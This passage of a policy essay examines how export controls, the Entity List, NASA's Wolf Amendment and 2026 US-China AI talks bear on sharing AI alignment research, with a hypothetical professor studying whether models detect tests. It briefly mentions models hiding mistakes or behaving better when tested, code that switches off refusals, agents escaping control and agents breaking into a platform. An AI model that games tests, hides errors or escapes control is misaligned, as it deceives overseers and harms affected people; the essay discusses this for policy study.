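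The United States put the revised control into effect in March 2022, along with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets people who meet its conditions export without applying for a licence. The exception covers most of the controlled tools and most countries. For China, it covers private recipients mainly when the purpose is to report a flaw or respond to an attack, and it generally excludes government bodies. Microsoft complained that researchers often can't tell whether someone they work with also works for a government.

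Defenders waited four years for the international exemption and more than eight for the American exception. The delay did less harm in the United States than it might have, because the control didn't take effect there until 2022, but European researchers had been subject to it since 2015. Nobody has to apply to use the exemption, so it is hard to say how often people rely on it.

The licence exception doesn't override the Entity List. After adding Huawei to the list in 2019, the Commerce Department issued a separate, temporary permission for Americans to tell the company about security flaws in its equipment. In August 2020 the department made a narrower version permanent, covering security research needed to keep existing networks and equipment reliable.

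### Standards meetings with Huawei

Technical standards let one company's phones work on another company's network. Engineers from rival companies write most of them together, so when the Commerce Department added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, Americans were unsure what they could say in meetings that its staff attended. Within a week, Commerce issued a temporary licence for work on 5G mobile standards. American companies wanted permanent permission, as did six senators, including Marco Rubio and Tom Cotton, who both favoured a hard line on China. They feared that Huawei would shape the standards while Americans stayed silent.

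In June 2020 the Commerce Department let Americans release low-level technology to Huawei and 114 of its affiliates when contributing to a standard, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Huawei Export Restrictions Revised* (2020). The rule didn't mention other companies on the Entity List that attended the same meetings. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* reports that American companies stopped sharing information in some standards bodies, and that some of those bodies came to see the United States as a less suitable place to meet.

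The department extended the permission to other listed parties in September 2022, but only to those it had listed under one section of the regulations. It had added more than 400 parties under other sections since June 2020. To use the rule safely, an engineer needed to know the legal basis for listing each company at a meeting. One organisation said its lawyers would probably keep it out of any meeting that a listed party might attend.

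In July 2024 the Commerce Department stopped basing the exemption on who was present. Technology or software is now outside the export rules if it is either low-level or within certain kinds of encryption, and if the sender releases it for work on a standard that is public or that the participants intend to publish. Companies had received the first permission after six days, but it took five years to get one that covered everybody they were likely to meet.

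The standard has to be public, but the material people exchange while writing or applying it doesn't. This makes the exemption wider in one respect than the fundamental research exclusion. If the professor and her colleague at Beihang joined a committee writing a public standard for checking whether a model can tell that it is being tested, she could probably send him her unpublished test software without an export licence, even if she never meant to release it.

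The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the exemption mainly by American interests. It concluded that losing influence over standards threatened national security more than releasing low-level technology to listed companies. Safety was a secondary argument, although one organisation warned that listed companies might keep security flaws to themselves if they were excluded. The bureau gave no figures on the exemption's use. One organisation said the 2022 version had already made compliance easier, but several others said it was still a burden.

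### NASA and China's lunar samples

Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment, which OMB wants to imitate across federal grants, has barred NASA from funding bilateral work with China's government or Chinese-owned companies. The ban covers Chinese universities, according to Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates*. A NASA-funded paper cannot have authors only from the United States and China, but adding a British author generally makes the work multilateral and therefore lawful. Chinese citizens can work on NASA projects if they have no post at a Chinese institution.

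NASA can go ahead with a particular bilateral activity if it certifies to Congress that the activity carries no risk of giving China technology or information with implications for national or economic security, and that it will not involve knowing contact with officials whom the United States has linked to human rights abuses. NASA must consult the FBI and send the certification at least 30 days before the activity.

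In autumn 2013, managers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California applied the amendment too strictly and turned Chinese citizens away from a conference on planets outside the solar system. Several American astronomers said they would boycott the meeting. Frank Wolf, the congressman behind the amendment, wrote to NASA that the law restricted bilateral dealings with China's government and companies, not individual Chinese citizens' attendance at a multilateral conference. NASA's administrator blamed mid-level managers, and within weeks the agency let the scientists reapply. NeurIPS later reversed its own mistake in a similar way.

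The lunar samples from China's Chang'e-5 mission were a harder case. The mission brought back 1,731 grams of rock and soil in December 2020. Within weeks, Clark (2021) reported in *Chinese mission returned nearly 4 pounds of lunar samples* that American access would depend on a change in US policy. China invited foreign applications in August 2023, and by the end of November NASA had certified to Congress that researchers it funded could apply, according to SpaceNews.

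NASA's lawyers then checked whether China's loan conditions complied with the amendment. NASA Administrator Bill Nelson saw no violation at that stage, according to KTVZ's *NASA administrator weighs in on China’s historic lunar far side samples*. He also said that any request for samples from the later Chang'e-6 mission would need the same vetting. China's space agency wanted the United States to remove the law.

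In April 2025 China chose seven institutions in six countries to borrow moon samples, including two in the United States, Brown University and Stony Brook University in New York. Science (2025) reported that the two universities were paying for the research themselves. According to Moon Monday, Tim Glotch of Stony Brook said he couldn't use NASA money because NASA and its Chinese counterpart had failed to agree on the terms of the loan. Live Science's *China is sharing priceless moon samples with international partners* reported that researchers in the other countries had public funding.

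NASA's certification therefore didn't lead to any NASA-funded research on the samples. It allowed American scientists to apply, but the two space agencies still had to agree on a contract. Private money paid for the work instead, as it might for the professor. The two agencies had more success with a smaller exchange in early 2021, when they shared data on the paths of their spacecraft around Mars to reduce the risk of a collision. This required little beyond the data itself, and both sides could see the benefit.

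It isn't publicly clear how often NASA has asked for such permission. In February 2026, Moolenaar and Senator Chuck Grassley asked the FBI for information on requests since 2015, which could provide an answer.

### Which case is most like alignment research

| | Time from problem to permission | Who pressed for it | What qualified | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALs, Soviet Union | Six months | Kennedy's officials | The general idea | Unclear |
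| Nuclear exchanges with China | About 14 years | Weapons scientists | Approved topics | Yes, until 1999 |
| Software flaws | Four years; over eight for the US exception | Security companies, researchers and members of Congress | Sharing with people who can fix the problem | Probably common, but uncounted |
| Standards | Six days for 5G; five years for all listed parties | US companies, standards bodies and senators | Low-level technology for a public standard | Uncounted |
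| Lunar samples | Almost three years | US scientists and NASA | One certified activity | Applications, but no NASA-funded research |

Supporters of sharing alignment methods often cite permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, because safer Soviet weapons also protected Americans. But a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, and the Soviet Union needed only the idea. Many alignment methods, by contrast, change how the whole model behaves, and developers may need substantial help to apply them.

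Software flaw reporting is a closer match to alignment research. Both fields depend on many private researchers and companies, and both produce findings that can help attackers as well as defenders. A researcher in either field may have good reason to warn one affected company before telling the public. The Wassenaar exemption shows that governments can protect such private warnings without requiring anyone to publish them.

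The comparison with software security flaws works best for a specific fault in a specific model. If an American team found that one of Zhipu's models hid its mistakes, Zhipu would be the obvious company to tell, just as a software maker is when its product has a flaw. A new method of training models to be honest has no single obvious recipient, because every developer could use it. It might also make their models more useful and easier to sell, as training from human feedback did. Fixing a security flaw rarely brings that kind of advantage.

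Software makers can also usually fix a flaw once they know about it. Alignment researchers may find a fault that nobody knows how to correct, and the next step is joint research, which goes well beyond a warning. Before the Wassenaar members wrote their exemption, security researchers had spent decades working out whom to tell about a flaw, how long to wait and when to publish. AI developers have far fewer established practices for officials to copy.

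The Wassenaar exemption also removed a control on a type of technology, while the professor's main difficulty is her colleague's employer. The standards rule and the permission to warn Huawei are better legal precedents for her case because both apply to listed parties. But companies won the standards rule partly by showing that the United States was losing influence without it. Alignment researchers would find it harder to show a comparable loss because nobody has measured how much the restrictions have harmed their field.

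Even an exemption modelled on vulnerability disclosure might not let the professor share her code for switching off refusals with her colleague at Beihang. She could send it to the model's developer, who is responsible for fixing the problem. Because her colleague just studies the model, he would qualify only if the developer had asked him to help fix it.

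## How an exemption for alignment research could be written, and what government talks offer instead

No government appears to have proposed exempting AI safety research from its research security rules, and no bill in the US Congress seems to contain such an exemption. H.R. 8901, NSF's ban on listed partners, OMB's grant proposal and China's proposed export controls all treat safety research like any other work. The closest to a proposal is the 2024 Venice statement, in which scientists asked governments to "carve out" AI safety as a field for cooperation but didn't draft a rule.

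Exempting alignment research would require changes to several rules made by different authorities. NSF could amend its ban, but only Congress could add an exemption to H.R. 8901, and the Commerce Department decides what people may send to listed institutions. For student visas, the State Department could treat alignment as an exempt field under Proclamation 10043 without a new law.

### Five possible designs

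The table shows how five designs would work if the professor in the hypothetical project had an NSF grant and her colleague worked at Beihang, a listed university.

| Design | Who decides | Likeliest abuse | The professor's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt alignment research by subject | Her university, and NSF if it checks | Teams describe other AI work as safety research | Allowed if the definition covers studies of how models detect tests |
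| Exempt anything the team will publish | The team, through its publication plans | A partner gets early results that never appear in print | Allowed |
| Exempt named venues or projects | The agency that keeps the list | A partner uses an approved project to learn about other work | Forbidden unless an approved programme adopts it |
| Use waivers | The agency head | Officials favour well-connected universities | Probably refused |
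| Share only between governments | Officials in both countries | One side withholds findings or collects intelligence | No joint work, though officials might pass on the results |

An exemption for alignment research would have to define alignment research. "Making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend" is too broad, since it covers the training from human feedback that helped turn GPT-3 into a commercial product. An agency could list particular tasks, such as searching a model's computations for signs of deception, but it would have to keep revising the list as methods changed. The exemption would also give researchers a new reason to call their work safety research.

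Universities might instead read a vague definition too narrowly. They face heavy penalties for false certificates, so a cautious research office would turn away projects that NSF meant to allow. NSF could prevent this by giving binding answers in advance. A professor would send in a short description and learn within, say, a month whether her project qualified. But she would then be asking for permission, which an exemption is supposed to make unnecessary.

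NSF could instead copy the publication test from the fundamental research exclusion into its grant conditions. This would be easier to apply, and officials could check afterwards whether a paper had appeared. Some honest projects produce no paper, so the rule could require teams to post their failed experiments too. That would also publish some of the practical knowledge that partners otherwise keep to themselves.

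This design has two drawbacks. It would protect open research in every field, so NSF would in effect abandon most of its ban. It also wouldn't cover safety findings that are too dangerous to publish, such as the professor's code for switching off a model's refusals.

A narrower exemption could combine the two tests. NSF might lift its ban for a project that met three conditions:

- It studies how to detect, measure or correct unintended behaviour in AI systems.
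- It uses only models that anyone can download.
- The team will publish its results, including failed experiments, within a year of finishing.

Nobody has proposed this wording, but it would address some of the objections to an exemption based on subject alone. A team that mislabelled its work would still have to publish it, and the partner would never handle a closed model. The professor's project would qualify, but her colleague would still learn how her group works, so the exemption wouldn't satisfy the House Select Committee on China. It also wouldn't help anyone study closed models, where some faults may appear first.

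An exemption that named approved venues or projects would let officials inspect a few organisations instead of thousands of research teams. For example, an agency could approve the conference behind the Singapore Consensus, or a shared programme for testing AI agents, after checking its membership and how it handles files. The Commerce Department's 2024 exemption for standards work is similar in that it applies regardless of who takes part. Naming venues or projects suits large, slow projects. But a professor working with one student and one colleague would have to persuade an approved programme to take on her idea, and a new administration could remove the programme from the list before she finished.

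Waivers would need the least new law, at least if Congress passed H.R. 8901, which provides for them. NSF's planned ban doesn't seem to include them. The main problem is that officials gain little by approving a project but could face a congressional hearing if the partner turned out to work on weapons. Deadlines for decisions and published reasons for refusals would help. An agency could also grant one waiver for a whole class of projects, such as all studies of public models for signs of deception. Such a waiver would work much like the general licence the Treasury issued for Iranian papers in 2004, and officials could withdraw it just as easily.

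If scientists could share findings only through their governments, the professor would give her results to a federal agency, which would decide whether to send them to China. Her colleague would do the same through a Chinese ministry. This could work for a short warning about a fault in a particular model, but it would work badly for research, where each result determines the next experiment and the two of them might need to exchange questions every day.

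The two governments have a science agreement, first signed in 1979, that could cover such exchanges. But when they extended it for five years in December 2024, they limited it to basic research, and the State Department said it would not support work on critical and emerging technologies. The American list of those technologies includes AI. The governments' newer talks on AI are therefore a likelier place to share safety findings.

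For open work on public models, the combined test looks like the best of these designs. Officials could check whether a project meets it, and the professor could plan around it. A separate permission to warn developers privately, modelled on the rules for reporting software flaws, would cover urgent findings that nobody should publish.

### The talks from May to September 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses in AI. The two governments had held an earlier round in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but never arranged a second.

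Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first session of the new dialogue in New York in September, according to China's state broadcaster. The session was part of a round of trade talks, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry expected to handle the follow-up through the same mechanism. Economic officials were in charge, which may help explain why research got little attention.

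Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue when Xi visited Washington later that month. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) describes its purpose as exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House used almost the same words but called the technology "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both texts, which also differ slightly on timing. The Chinese government said the next exchange would take place in November, and the White House said "by November".

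The leaders also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They didn't sign a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*, published by the American nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

### The incident channel

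Bessent described the channel as an emergency line. He hoped the two sides would also agree on how to handle the main risks, including AI agents escaping control and non-state groups launching attacks, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an American company's agents did the same to a Chinese platform, a quick call could prevent officials in Beijing from suspecting the US government, as they might at first.

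EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

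Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, lists similar gaps. It calls for the two countries to decide how quickly they must report an incident, what information they must share, and what happens if one doesn't comply. Its other suggestions for the November talks are a common way to grade AI risks and a larger role for other countries.

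Even a well-designed channel would carry only some safety information. Suppose an American laboratory found that a common training method taught models to hide their mistakes. Chinese developers would benefit from knowing, but the finding might not count as an incident, because no model had yet caused harm.

### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He added that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio was less encouraging that day, saying there had been conversations "at a technical level" but there was nothing to announce, as IANS reported in *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

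Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The main result came from Bessent, who said the next day the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go further than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions only a general call from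 Xi to keep AI under human control. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the new understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks mentions a separate session. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as planned for that month. The governments may regard the leaders' meeting as the November exchange. If so, it produced the military understanding but no published exchange of testing methods and no announcement that the incident channel was working. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

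Joint research seems never to have been on the agenda. The September texts don't mention it, and neither do Yuyuan Tantian's suggestions or the reports of Bessent's November speech. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices came closest. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, similarly suggested that the two sides might start by exchanging limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, EconoTimes reports.

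The talks also don't appear to have covered visas, grant conditions or restricted-party lists. Meanwhile, the United States kept tightening its restrictions. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department took steps to further limit China's access to advanced AI chips.

### What the two countries' documents have in common

Before the 2026 talks began, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues tried to identify suitable subjects for them. For *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (May 2025), they analysed more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries in their original languages. They sorted the contents using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, then compared which risks the documents described and how each country proposed to manage them.

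Siddiqui and colleagues found strong or moderate overlap in several areas and concluded that these offered practical openings for official dialogue. In documents from both countries, they found concern about whether people can understand how algorithms reach decisions and whether AI systems work reliably. They also found shared support for involving many kinds of organisations in governance and for using AI to improve safety.

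The method can show which subjects officials in both countries are willing to discuss in public, but not what they would agree to do about them. Similar words may also refer to different aims. A Chinese rule on transparency might require an app to tell users that it recommends videos automatically, while an interpretability researcher wants to know which computations produced a particular answer.

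Reliability is a difficult subject for cooperation even though both countries want reliable AI. RAND worries that more reliable models would also make China's weapons more useful. The governments' 2026 agenda avoided most of this problem because it focused on incidents and human control, which they can discuss without sharing techniques.

### Whether talks can replace scientists' joint work

Governments can do some things that scientists can't. They can pass on a confidential warning without asking a university for permission, and they can order a company to act on a warning from the other side. Talks between officials also transfer much less practical research skill than a summer spent working in a laboratory, so people who oppose joint research can still support the talks.

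But talks alone don't produce new safety methods. Abiri argues that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, and that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. To agree on that, officials would need tests that both sides trusted, and scientists would have to design them.

Unofficial meetings between scientists have also been more regular than the official ones. After Geneva, the two governments took more than two years to hold another session on AI, while researchers from both countries met in Venice and London. Some people involved in the unofficial meetings now inform the official debate. Yuyuan Tantian spoke to a central participant in the unofficial US-China dialogues before listing its topics for November.

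This is good evidence that official talks benefit from contact between scientists, but weaker evidence that they depend on joint laboratory work. American and Chinese officials could each consult their own experts, who already read the other country's papers and can download many of its models. The Cold War agreements on nuclear testing relied heavily on scientists who knew how to detect explosions, but most of those scientists worked for their own governments.

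The case for joint work is strongest where each side has to trust the other's measurements. If the governments start exchanging test methods, they will need to know whether a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, because such a model could pass an agreed test and still be dangerous. The professor and her colleague are studying this question. American and Chinese teams could investigate it separately, but officials would have more reason to believe the answer if the teams had run the experiments together.
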